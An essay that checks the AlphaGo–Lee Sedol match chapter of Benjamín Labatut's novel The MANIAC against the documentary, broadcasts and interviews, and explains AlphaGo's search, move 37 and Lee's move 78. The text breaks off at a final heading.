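# The AlphaGo–Lee Sedol match in Benjamín Labatut's The MANIAC

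## The novel's last part, its sources and the match it retells

*The MANIAC* (2023) is a novel by the Chilean writer Benjamín Labatut about the people and ideas behind the digital computer and artificial intelligence. Each of its three parts follows one man. The short first part is about Paul Ehrenfest, an Austrian physicist who despaired of what physics and Europe were becoming and who in 1933 shot his disabled son and then himself. The long middle part is about John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs and gave the modern computer its basic design. The novel is named after the MANIAC, an early computer at Los Alamos that followed that design. The final part, "Lee or The Delusions of Artificial Intelligence", is set in Seoul in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol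 at the board game Go.

Tony, a blogger, noticed in *New Book* that von Neumann, who died in 1957, is never named in the novel's last eighty or so pages. Labatut links him to the match earlier, in a deathbed scene that The Marginalian (2023) quotes. Someone asks von Neumann what a computer would need before it could think and behave like a human being. He whispers that "it would have to grow, not be built", that it would have to understand language, and that it would have to play, like a child. AlphaGo met the condition of play by playing Go. It perhaps partly met the condition of growth, since it got its skill from training on games and not from rules of strategy that programmers wrote, but it had no language.

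It is doubtful that von Neumann ever said this. The Millions' *The Truthful Distortions of ‘The MANIAC’* (2024) traces another of his late speeches in the novel to an essay he wrote for *Fortune* in 1955, which Labatut paraphrased freely, but it gives no such origin for the three conditions, so it is safest to treat them as Labatut's own. Other accounts link von Neumann to the match more loosely. The publisher's description, on Paragraph Books' *The MANIAC* page, ties the match to his unfinished work on "a self-reproducing machine", although AlphaGo did not reproduce itself in any sense he would have recognised. Simon (2023), in *Nightmares of Reason*, treats the program as a descendant, one of "Johnny's AI children". That seems closer to how the book works, since AlphaGo's match comes after von Neumann has left the story.

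### Go and the terms of the match

Go, called baduk in Korea, began in China about 3,000 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules take minutes to learn, yet the game has more than 10 to the power of 170 possible positions, according to *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, a chapter in a book on DeepMind's later program AlphaZero. No computer can search through that many. Chess programs overtook the best humans in the 1990s with fast search and hand-written rules for judging a position, but the same approach failed in Go, where strong players rely heavily on a feel for shape.

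Professional Go ranks run from 1 dan up to 9 dan. In October 2015 AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, five games to none. Lee was a 9 dan with eighteen world titles.

Google DeepMind (2016) announced the terms on 22 February: five games without handicap at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, from 9 to 15 March, with a $1 million prize for the winner that would go to charity if AlphaGo won. Each side had two hours a game and then three overtime periods of sixty seconds. A player used up a period only by taking more than sixty seconds over a move. White received 7.5 points for moving second. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and a strong amateur, sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones.

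| Game | Date (2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and all five games ended in resignation. The organisers had decided beforehand that the players would complete all five games whatever the score. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) recorded that AlphaGo had secured the match by the end of Game 3, so Lee's one win came after the match was decided.

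### Reportage, and what Labatut has said about it

The final part runs to 84 pages by Simon's count. In the middle part, people who knew von Neumann (the physicists Richard Feynman and Eugene Wigner, his second wife Klára Dán) talk about him in the first person, in monologues that Labatut made up. The final part instead has a third-person narrator, who gives clock times to the minute and attributes quoted remarks to real people by name. The Millions calls it "compelling reportage", and it does feel like that. The trouble is that most readers will take a quotation from a press conference as something the person said, whereas they can tell that a monologue by Feynman about a dead friend is invented.

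Labatut has been open about this method. He told Claire Allfree of *The Telegraph* in August 2023 that all the science in his books is true, but that "everything a writer writes is fiction". Discussing his previous book, *When We Cease to Understand the World*, with Dahn (2022) in *Author Q&A*, he said that a writer must be willing to "pervert and distort your raw materials" to reach the kind of truth that belongs to fiction. His example was a story in that book in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger puts his lover's pearl earrings in his ears to concentrate. Labatut was sure the story was apocryphal, but he thought the image beautiful and built a novella on it. He told Nowakowski, in *Benjamín Labatut*, "I'm not a history writer. I write fiction and clearly nothing else."

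These statements answer the charge of deceit well enough, but they are less help to someone who wants to know what happened in Seoul, because Labatut doesn't say in any of them which sentences he altered. Even if we accept his assurance about the science, it covers how AlphaGo worked, not who said what. In Publishers Weekly's *Benjamín Labatut at the Limit of Thought* (2023), he dismissed the rest as "just history", which people can find elsewhere. That is true of this match, since cameras ran throughout and the game records survive.

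Labatut's most important source was *AlphaGo* (2017), Greg Kohs's documentary about the match, which he has named as one of the inspirations for the book. The Millions finds that watching it deepens one's respect for the precision of the writing. *The master of Go* (2025), a Booktrek blog post, compares the final part with its sources and concludes that the documentary gave it its narrative structure, and that some scenes are in effect a reshoot. If so, agreement between book and film shows mainly that Labatut watched closely. The "delusions" in the part's title also have a source in the documentary, where the word is prominent, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, confirms in *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI* that his team used "delusion" to name a fault in AlphaGo's judgement.

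### Lee Sedol

Labatut portrays Lee as possessed by Go. The game "was like breathing to him", the narrator says, "a process that he could not stop". Lee then says in his own voice that he has a Go board in his head and places stones on it while he drinks, watches television dramas or plays billiards.

The quotation is genuine. It comes from a *Korea JoongAng Daily* interview of 19 March 2013, which survives in a forum copy as Chae Yoon-kyung's *Interview with Lee Sedol* (2013). Lee said in the interview, "I always think about baduk. There is a baduk board in my head." Labatut changed "baduk" to "Go" but otherwise reproduced the quotation almost word for word.

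The gloss about breathing is harder to reconcile with the same interview, in which Lee comes across as drier and more worldly. In his next answer he says that his mind wanders even in important games, to lunch, his clothes or, on a Friday, the traffic on the way home. He cares about prize money "the most" because for a professional it amounts to pride. He had earned 720 million won (about $662,000) the year before, and he planned to retire within three years and promote the game in the United States. Other parts of the interview do fit Labatut's portrait of him as an artist. Lee wants his games "to remain pieces of art", and he describes a bleak spell at fourteen, soon after he turned professional, when his parents were on their distant island, his brother was in the army, and stress left him with nerve damage and trouble speaking.

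Labatut changed a second anecdote much more. Kim Ji-yeong, a presenter on the Korean channel Baduk TV, told the same newspaper in 2016 about a night when she and Lee drank until two in the morning. In her original account, which *The master of Go* transcribes, Lee then replayed every move of a game he had won because there was one he did not understand. In the novel, Kim says that Lee was "falling down drunk" and asked her to come home with him to look at the game, which he had only just finished. He replayed the stones of both colours, and she adds that the puzzling move was one "made by himself!"

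Most of these additions are colour, but the novel attributes them to a living person speaking about another living person, and readers cannot tell that she did not say them. The last addition, only three words long, changes the meaning. In the newspaper, the move could have been either player's, and the story shows a conscientious professional who hates to leave a question open. In the novel, Lee cannot explain a move he came up with himself. Labatut has repeatedly said that he writes about what people cannot comprehend, and the added words turn a story about diligence into one about that subject.

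The February announcement quoted Lee as "confident that I can win, at least this time". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported that he still expected to win on the eve of the first game, but that an explanation of how the program worked had left him less sure of a 5–0 sweep. His confidence was understandable, because he had seen only the games against Fan Hui, and Hassabis concedes in *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI* that Lee would have thrashed that version. When DeepMind announced the challenge in January, its program was still considerably weaker than Lee, and the company was counting on its rate of improvement.

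### Demis Hassabis

Labatut sets Lee against Hassabis, a childhood chess prodigy who turned to artificial intelligence and founded the company that made AlphaGo. That outline is accurate. Hassabis recalls starting chess at about four and buying his first computer at around eight with his winnings from an under-tens tournament. At about twelve he began work on a program for the board game Othello, which beat his younger brother. He had taken a year away from lessons at ten to concentrate on chess, and he reached master strength by thirteen, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

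Hassabis then designed computer games, studied computer science at Cambridge, ran his own games studio, and took a doctorate in neuroscience on memory and imagination. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it four years later. By his account, the Go project began when a Google executive asked how long it would take to beat a world champion and Hassabis answered, without thinking, that it might take two years.

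Mallaby's biography came out three years after the novel, so Labatut could not have used it as a source, and it is a useful check on the novel's tone as well as its dates. Labatut did not have to invent much in his talk of gods and spirits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* describes a book based on more than thirty hours of conversation, in which Hassabis himself says that the true reason to build artificial intelligence was "to draw closer to what might be called God". Knowles finds this register tiresome in Mallaby and complains that making AI "otherworldly" distracts from an extraordinary but human life. Labatut used the same word approvingly when he told Nowakowski about the match's two famous moves.

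### Four kinds of change

*The master of Go* gives a long, slightly disorganized list of the novel's liberties, most of which fall into four categories. The blogger is an amateur, but gives time stamps for many claims and admits to being unable to identify one speaker. The post's transcription of the 2013 interview is accurate, which is some reason to trust the rest.

The novel most often changes its sources by adding detail, and Kim's drinking story is the clearest example. Sometimes it only makes a statement stronger. At the last press conference, Hassabis spoke of a "mind-blowing game", which the novel turns into the most mind-blowing experience of his life.

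Giving a line to a different speaker can matter more. The American commentator Chris Garlock said at a press conference that people would be talking about these games for years to come. Labatut gives the thought to Hassabis, so a spectator's enthusiasm becomes the winning side's claim about its own place in history. In Game 5 of the novel, a commentator wonders aloud whether this is what a player of 10 or 11 dan would look like, a rank above any that exists. In the documentary, someone else makes the remark in an interview and adds that "we don't quite understand it", which Labatut's commentator changes to "it just doesn't make sense to us". The new wording loses the original speaker's expectation of catching up one day and makes the commentator sound permanently shut out.

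Labatut also splices words from several occasions into one speech. Lee's statements to the press in the novel combine what he said at the press conferences, at the awards ceremony and in sit-down interviews for the film. Hassabis's remark about "the culmination of a twenty-year dream" also comes from an interview, where he said "for us". Labatut moved it to the press conference and changed it to "for me", which suits a story about two solitary men. The plural was accurate, since Hassabis has described talking over the problem of Go with David Silver, later AlphaGo's lead researcher, in the evenings at his games studio nearly two decades earlier.

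Changes to the order of events are the hardest to spot, because every event may be real. After the match, the Korea Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan certificate. In the novel, Lee has already left the stage when this happens, but the documentary shows him present for it.

Some of these changes come from Kohs's documentary. For Game 4, Kohs joined remarks that commentators had made at different points in a live broadcast, and the novel keeps some of his cuts. For what was said during play, the full broadcasts are therefore better evidence than the documentary.

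## Move 37: the machine's strange move in Game 2

Labatut tells the story of move 37 mostly through the people watching it. The commentators cannot believe the move, Lee thinks about it for a very long time, and its beauty seems to come from outside the human world. One chapter of the final part is titled "Not of This World". In a review for Full Stop, Adam Fales lists this title alongside "God's Touch" and "The God of Go", and argues that Labatut does not use this religious language as praise, since the divine in his books produces as much horror as beauty.

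The prose is plainer than the titles. The New York Review of Books reviewer noticed that the pace slows here and that Labatut spends a lot of space on board positions. Readers still get a strong impression of a mind at work. Trapani (2024), in *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, writes that some of AlphaGo's moves defy convention so completely that the machine "seems to be thinking" instead of using brute force.

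Labatut gave his own reading in October 2023, in NPR's *Benjamín Labatut's novel 'The Maniac' follows an AI scientist troubled by his work*. He said Lee had spent his life looking for a beauty he suspected existed but could not reach, then met it in AlphaGo as "a new type of beauty" and "found it terrifying". Labatut added that two moves of the match had "never been considered in the entire history of humanity".

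Lee does not sound terrified in his own statements. In an interview for the documentary he said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative", and that the move had made him think about Go in a new light. The New York Review of Books quotes him calling it "not just a good, or great, or a powerful move" but a "meaningful" one. At the press conference after Game 2 he was more matter-of-fact, saying that AlphaGo had played "a nearly perfect game" and that he had not felt ahead at any point. Lee may have felt more than he told reporters, but the terror seems to be more Labatut's than Lee's. Labatut used the same adjective when speaking for himself in the NPR interview, where he called humanity's inability to see its own future "both fascinating and absolutely terrifying".

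### The afternoon of 10 March

AlphaGo played black in Game 2, so move 37 was its nineteenth stone. Lee had just played on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed its stone diagonally next to his, one line nearer the centre.

A shoulder hit is an ordinary move, normally played on the fourth line against a stone on the third. The opponent gets some secure territory along the edge, and the attacker gets a wall facing the centre, which may be useful later. Pressing down on a fourth-line stone from the fifth line gives the opponent an extra row of territory. Professionals had learned to regard that as too much to give up for influence over the centre, which is hard to count.

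Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, was explaining the game on DeepMind's English broadcast with Chris Garlock. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off, because he assumed someone had relayed the move incorrectly. Once it was clear that AlphaGo had played there, he came to call the move "creative" and "unique". Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since losing to AlphaGo, told Cade Metz of *WIRED* that it was "not a human move" and that he had never seen a human play it. He also kept calling it beautiful. The beauty in Labatut's scene therefore has a source in Seoul, although it was Fan Hui who spoke of it there, and he did so with delight.

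Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply, about an eighth of his time for the whole game. He then extended his stone to the fifth line, directly against AlphaGo's.

Accounts differ on where Lee was when AlphaGo played move 37. Metz wrote that Lee left the match room and then took fifteen minutes to reply, which suggests that the move drove him out. According to *Neuron Makers*, an unsigned online history, Lee was already outside smoking. *Neuron Makers* is not very reliable, since it places the move late in the morning and play began at one in the afternoon, but its version is still more likely. A player's clock runs only on his own turn, so Lee could smoke without losing time while AlphaGo was calculating, but a cigarette after the move would have used up time he badly needed. This is only an argument from plausibility, and the uncut broadcast would be better evidence than either account.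 The order of events matters for the drama because, if Lee was already outside, the move surprised him when he returned and his leaving was not a reaction to it.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Looking ahead in Go is difficult for a program for two reasons. There are too many possible moves at each turn, and the game goes on too long to follow any line of play to its end. DeepMind trained one neural network to address each problem. A neural network is a large set of numerical connections that training adjusts until the network gives useful outputs. Hassabis explained in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* that the policy network reduces the number of moves the program has to look at, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to look.

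DeepMind first trained the policy network, which takes a board position and gives every possible move a probability. The training used 30 million positions from about 160,000 games, each paired with the move the human player had made, and adjusted the network's connections to make that move more probable. By the end, the network predicted the human move 57 percent of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*, against a previous record of 44 percent. The games came from an online server where most of the strong players were amateurs, although Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes them as games by professionals.

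Because this network could only imitate, DeepMind made a copy and had it play against versions of itself, strengthening the choices that led to wins and weakening those that led to losses. The improved copy beat the original in about 80 percent of their games, but without looking ahead it still played only at the level of a decent amateur.

DeepMind then trained the value network on 30 million positions from the self-play games, each labelled with the game's eventual winner. The network learned to estimate the result from the position alone, which earlier Go programs could not do reliably.

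During a real game, AlphaGo used its networks in a tree search. It ran many simulations, each following a line of moves from the current position until it reached a position it had not yet examined. It scored that position with the value network and with a fast playout to the end of the game, then used the result to update its estimate of every move along the line. When its thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move its simulations had tried most often. It examined around 60,000 positions a second, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million. Trapani's contrast with brute force is fair to that extent, though AlphaGo still searched far more than any human could.

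David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind published the rule that steers each simulation in *Nature* in January 2016. At every step the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's estimated value so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term raises the score of moves that have done well, and the second raises the score of moves with a high P, though by less as n grows. If the search keeps passing over a move, n stays at zero while N grows, so the move's score slowly rises.

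That slow rise can lead the search to consider a move no human would play. The following example uses invented values for the moves and c = 5. A rare move has P = 0.0001, no visits and Q = 0. The favourite has P = 0.3, Q = 0.1 and 60 percent of all visits.

| Visits to the position (N) | Score of the rare move | Score of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 100,000 | 0.158 | 0.108 |

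After 10,000 visits, the program still follows the favourite move. The rare move's score catches up at about 50,000 visits and is higher by 100,000, so the program tries it unless a third move scores higher still.

The human-trained network can delay a strange move but cannot rule it out, because the search then depends on AlphaGo's own evaluation. Suppose the first simulations give the rare move a value of 0.05. Its score falls below the favourite's after two visits, and the search drops it for a long while. If they give it 0.15, its value alone exceeds the favourite's whole score, and the search keeps returning to it until it may become the most visited move on the board.

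Silver and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they took P from the network that imitated humans, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player. They suggested that this helps the search because human players consider a wider range of promising moves.

Lee faced a later version of AlphaGo, with better networks, a better search and Google's specialised chips. In DeepMind's internal tests, it won more than half its games against the version that had beaten Fan Hui, even when it gave that version a head start of three or four stones. DeepMind warned that ratings based on games between related programs should be treated with caution. The published rule therefore shows the kind of process that produced move 37, but the exact numbers in Seoul may have been different.

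### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google announced that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". This figure is almost certainly P, the policy network's output for that point on the board. It estimates how likely a person would be to play there and does not measure how good the move is.

The New York Review of Books's 2025 essay on Labatut wrongly says that Lee's famous move in Game 4 had a one-in-ten-thousand "chance of winning", and it attaches the same probability to move 37. Google did give that figure for both moves, but as the chance that a human would play them. A move with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning almost certainly loses, and AlphaGo, which looked for the best chance of winning, would not have chosen it in an even game with hundreds of alternatives.

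There were 36 stones on the board, which left 325 empty points, so a player choosing among them at random would have had a 1 in 325 chance of picking AlphaGo's move. The policy network gave the move a probability about thirty times lower, because it had learned that strong players actively avoid such moves.

The one-in-10,000 figure is a network's estimate for a single position, not a count of fifth-line shoulder hits in real games. Small errors in training can greatly change an estimate this low. The network was also trained mostly on amateurs' games, so the figure is weak evidence about what Lee or Redmond might have considered. A low probability alone doesn't make a move special, since most moves that people almost never play are bad. Move 37 stands out because the search chose it despite the network's low estimate, and it turned out to be sound.

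### How alien was it?

An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who reviewed the game for the website Go Game Guru, was impressed by the move but not overwhelmed. He called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and Lee's reply "exquisite". He thought control of the game passed back and forth several times before the endgame, and he used the word "brilliant" only for three much later AlphaGo moves, 151, 157 and 159.

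That is hard to reconcile with Lee's feeling that he had never led. Hassabis gave a third version, in which AlphaGo estimated that it had a high chance of winning from around the middle of the game, while the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. An may have seen swings that did not happen. None of the three said that Lee lost the game at move 37.

Later analysis also makes the move look less dramatic. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a free program that became much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played "exactly the same move". It also picks Lee's reply as the best one. Its estimate of who is winning hardly changes during these moves, and it rates other ways of playing the position as about equally good. The New York Review of Books therefore overstates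 the move's importance when it calls it the "linchpin" of a strategy Lee never imagined.

AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, gave move 37 a probability of about 0.01 percent. A recent KataGo policy network, which learned by playing against itself, gives it roughly 25 percent before any search, making it one of the network's top candidates.

This changes what kind of achievement the move was. The sequences that follow it are short, and a professional can read them without much trouble. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shape will be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later, which neither a person nor a program can settle by calculation alone. That judgment takes a feel for shape. Professionals have enough of it to find moves that good amateurs would never consider, and AlphaGo had even more in this kind of position. Its move therefore showed a stronger form of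 a skill that human players also have, rather than something from another world.

Some of the strangeness in Game 2 arose because AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90 percent chance of winning by two points over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. Human players usually treat a bigger lead as a safer one. When AlphaGo played move 167, commentators thought it was a blunder that gave Lee a chance, and An wondered afterwards whether such slack-looking moves were better understood as declarations of victory. *AlphaGo*, an online archive of the program's games, records that in 2017 a team of five Chinese professionals tried a trick to gain a point or two at the end of a lost game, and AlphaGo gave them far more because it made no difference to the result.

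Labatut states that nobody in history had considered the move. Taken literally, this is true of almost any move at that stage, because Go games rarely repeat one another for 36 moves. If he meant the type of move, the claim is doubtful. The shoulder hit is a standard technique that AlphaGo used one line higher than usual, and An called it "rare", which is weaker than "unprecedented". Fan Hui's remark that he had never seen a human play it is good evidence of surprise, but it reflects only one player's experience.

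The record supports the narrower claim that leading professionals in 2016 would have rejected the move on sight, as Redmond did when he took the stone off his board. Soon after the match, one of AlphaGo's researchers told the University of Toronto that the move could "challenge long-held beliefs about the game". The belief here was that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away too much territory, and players can revise such a belief once they see a counterexample.

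## Move 78: Lee's winning move and AlphaGo's collapse

Lee Sedol had already lost the first three games, and therefore the match, when he began Game 4 on 13 March 2016. The day before, he had apologised to the public for his play. In the novel he plays slowly and cautiously, with his head to one side "as if listening to a far-off rumble", and gives up almost the whole board while his clock runs down. Reporters gather outside the playing room, expecting a quick defeat. Then he plays move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board, "like a bolt of lightning". The Chinese champion Gu Li jumps out of his seat, shouting about God, and DeepMind's programmers realise that AlphaGo "had become delusional".

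Much of this is accurate, including the times on Lee's clock. Labatut gives Lee 51 minutes left at move 54 and 34 at move 69. This is consistent with Fan Hui's published commentary, which *The master of Go* quotes beside the novel and which gives him 42 minutes at move 63. Fan Hui also mentions the rumour and the crowd, but he wrote only of "people", and Labatut made them reporters.

The novel is less reliable on Lee's strategy. Lee was playing what Go players call *amashi*, not giving up the board. In *amashi*, White takes solid territory early, lets Black build a large, loose framework, and invades it late. Redmond explained the plan to his fellow commentator the next day (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). Honinbo Shuwa, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, was famous for this strategy. Lee had been trying it since Game 2, and this was the first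 time it worked.

Labatut also changes what Fan Hui meant. In the commentary, Fan Hui marvels at the risk Lee takes by passing up a chance to link a group of stones to safety, and asks, "Was he really not afraid of dying?" In the novel, he asks almost the same question in despair at Lee's passivity, his "stubborn refusal to engage with the computer". The novel has him write it "in his notes", as if during play. DeepMind published the commentary six months later, after Fan Hui had gone through the games with the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, according to Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*.

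### The shouting

Fan Hui compared the wedge to an earthquake that tore open the cracks in Black's fortress, and added that Lee's "painstaking preparations" were about to succeed. Labatut kept the tearing but replaced the earthquake with lightning. This small change makes the move seem to come from nowhere, whereas an earthquake that opens existing cracks suits a plan Lee had been working on for three games.

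Labatut treats the spoken reactions more freely. *The master of Go* traced most of them to the broadcasts and the documentary:

| Words in the novel | Speaker in the novel | What the sources have |
|---|---|---|
| "The hand of God! That is a divine move!" | Gu Li | Gu Li, "The divine move!" |
| "That would be so cool if it works", then "That is such an exciting move" | Garlock, then Redmond | Redmond speaks first and Garlock last |
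| "Did anything strange happen before it started acting this way?" | Hassabis | David Silver, who broke off partway through the question |
| "What's it doing there!" | Hassabis, screaming | Hassabis, in similar words, without a scream |
| "Oh, that is ridiculous!" and a speech about AlphaGo's mistakes | A Korean television host | The host made only the first exclamation |

Gu Li's cry matters least. "Hand of God" and "divine move" are both common translations of the same Go expression, so Labatut mostly has him repeat himself.

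The change to Redmond and Garlock's exchange matters more. On the live broadcast, Redmond called the wedge exciting and said it would "change the equation", and they discussed it for some time before Garlock said it would be cool "if it works". *The master of Go* attributes Labatut's cut to the documentary. That explains why the exchange is so short in the book, but not why the order of the remarks is reversed. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine-made transcript of the film without speakers' names, the excited remarks still come before "if that works". Labatut seems to have reversed the order himself. His version ends with the certainty of Redmond, a 9-dan professional, instead of Garlock's doubt, which turned out to be justified.

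After the Korean host's one exclamation, the novel gives her lines from Redmond, Garlock and a second English-language team, the 9-dan professional Kim Myungwan and his partner Andrew Jackson. She asks whether AlphaGo's operator has misclicked and then answers that he hasn't, an exchange between two people in the film. She also announces that this is the first time in four games that AlphaGo has made mistakes. The commentator in the film said only that they had not seen "moves like that" before, a safer claim because commentators had already accused AlphaGo of a clear mistake in Game 1.

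### The control room

Labatut has Hassabis slip out of the playing room, run downstairs and storm in on the programmers. Hassabis then asks them Silver's question, screams at the next move on the screen, and describes Lee's expression as a "What the fuck is it doing?" look. The observation about Lee's face is real, though Labatut added the obscenity, and Hassabis did say that AlphaGo's estimate seemed to have fallen off a cliff.

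The people in the film are worried, but also embarrassed and rather funny. One wonders whether AlphaGo has a master plan and is told "No." Another looks at the move it is about to play and predicts that Lee will laugh. A team member recalls a sinking feeling in his stomach and, at the same moment, relief that Lee was "actually in with a chance now". Labatut gives everyone in the room the sinking feeling but leaves out the relief. This makes the scene a simpler contest between the company and Lee, although some of the company's own people were glad for him.

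At the press conference, DeepMind presented the defeat as useful. Lee and Park (2017), in *'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*, quote Silver saying that the team had come to Seoul partly to have a very strong player find the "holes" in AlphaGo's knowledge. A company would probably say this after a televised loss whether or not it was true, but the team had known about the holes beforehand.

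### What went wrong inside AlphaGo

In the documentary, the team finds that the policy network had given the wedge a probability of 0.007 percent, or about 1 in 14,000, which DeepMind rounded to 1 in 10,000. Because the probability was so low, the tree search had explored very little of what might follow the wedge.

This mattered on the next turn, because AlphaGo keeps the part of its search that follows from the move its opponent plays. When it expects the move, much of its analysis is already done. It had almost none to reuse after the wedge, and it did not take extra time to make up for this. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, the amateurs discussing the game with Solomon posted a chart of each player's time, which shows AlphaGo answering in its usual minute or so.

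AlphaGo's answer, move 79, was the mistake. Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong there but had not detected the error until about move 87. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes his follow-up, which said that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at "around 70%" at move 79, before the estimate "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo therefore made four moves, from 79 to 85, relying on a badly wrong estimate. The novel also exaggerates when its programmers say that AlphaGo had been "massacring Lee" just before the wedge. AlphaGo was ahead by its own 70 percent estimate, but in Game 3 that estimate had climbed towards 100 percent.

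The lack of earlier analysis explains why AlphaGo was unprepared, but not why a minute of fresh search led it to the wrong reply. Aja Huang suggested two possible causes, each followed by a question mark, in his slides for a talk at Leiden University that June. The Go player who posts as wineandgolover started a discussion of the talk, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, in which another member summarised the slides. One possible cause was a horizon effect, in which a move's consequences lie too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weakness in the value network, which had seen too few similar positions in training.

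In the documentary, someone in the control room notices that AlphaGo was looking 95 moves ahead when it went wrong, while its usual maximum was 50 or 60. This suggests that depth alone was not the problem, since a search can follow one line very far and still miss a good reply near the start of another. Huang said that the latest version of AlphaGo answered the wedge correctly, apparently after a lot more training and not because anyone had fixed a single fault.

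The moves that made commentators laugh were a separate problem. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), AlphaGo played strange, point-losing moves late in the game, when it already estimated that it was behind. Once every sensible move seems to lose, a program that chooses moves only by their chance of winning has little reason to prefer a sensible move to a crude threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it. This probably explains AlphaGo's moves, which look like madness but were based on a more accurate estimate than the earlier 70 percent.

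### Two meanings of "delusion"

In the documentary, a member of DeepMind's team explains before the match that AlphaGo understood most positions extremely well but had "tricky lumps" of knowledge that it understood very poorly. There it could be "completely delusional", confidently misjudging a position by treating a group of stones as alive (safe from capture) when it was dead, or the reverse. Fan Hui had helped expose this weakness in practice games, but the team had not fixed it when they froze the code before the match.

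Silver recalled that such holes appeared in roughly one game in five, and that he had correctly predicted AlphaGo might lose one game in Seoul this way (Hsu, 2020). If each game carried an independent one-in-five risk, the chance of at least one such failure in five games was 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, though a strong opponent still had to take advantage of it. DeepMind had half expected such a fault, and Labatut is right to call the collapse the programmers' "worst fears" coming true.

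Labatut also links AlphaGo's delusion to the disturbed minds earlier in the novel. The first part is subtitled "The Discovery of the Irrational" and the second "The Mad Dreams of Reason", so readers have already met Ehrenfest and von Neumann when they reach "The Delusions of Artificial Intelligence". The narrator likens the program to them by saying that it needed more than twenty moves to "recover its sanity". The title can also refer to people's delusions about artificial intelligence, which is perhaps the better reading.

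Labatut's language of madness has a precedent in the film, where one of the team says that AlphaGo "somehow became crazy". Hassabis was more careful on the day. In a tweet that NPR quotes, he explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only "the output of #AlphaGo value net". Going by that output, Labatut places the delusion too late. His programmers diagnose it when they see the winning probability collapse, but AlphaGo was deluded earlier, while its estimate was still too high, and the drop corrected that error.

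### Does the wedge work?

Move 78 impressed the professionals who watched it. Redmond called it "really brilliant" after the game, in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). But some players doubted it within hours. In a thread that apetresc (2016) started that day, another member reported that Kim Myungwan and Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, had tried the wedge on their broadcast and could not make it work if Black answered correctly.

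AlphaGo's better reply was L10, the point directly below Lee's wedge stone, which would have put the stone in atari (threatened to capture it on the next move). AlphaGo instead played K10, diagonally below the wedge. An Younggil said that he had missed L10 while watching. Solomon went back through the broadcasts of Gu Li and Ke Jie, another top Chinese player, and found that neither had looked at L10 when discussing the wedge. Gu Li therefore seems to have called the move divine without having considered the reply that refutes it.

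By the next day Redmond had gone over the game with Silver and others from DeepMind and changed his mind. Garlock reports that he was now convinced the move "didn't actually work". Later computer analysis supports this view. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo's evaluation still gives Black a comfortable lead after the wedge.

AlphaGo could have been winning even though it went on to lose. Players often throw away winning positions, and Black had a good reply available. Someone in the documentary mistakenly argues that if AlphaGo could not convert its advantage, "that means it wasn't actually winning".

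Solomon makes a fairer case for Lee, arguing that the wedge was still his best move because he was losing anyway and it set the most difficult problem. That seems right, because no move in a lost position wins against perfect play, so the sensible choice is the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. "Brilliant" can describe such a move, but "divine" is harder to justify if it means a move that a perfect player would respect.

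Lee still had to play carefully after the wedge to win the game, and this play was less exciting than the wedge but at least as impressive. According to the American Go E-Journal, he used up his two hours and two of his overtime periods, then played for nearly two more hours with sixty seconds a move. One mistake could have lost him the game, and the British Go Association says that he played very accurately.

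### Lee's own explanation

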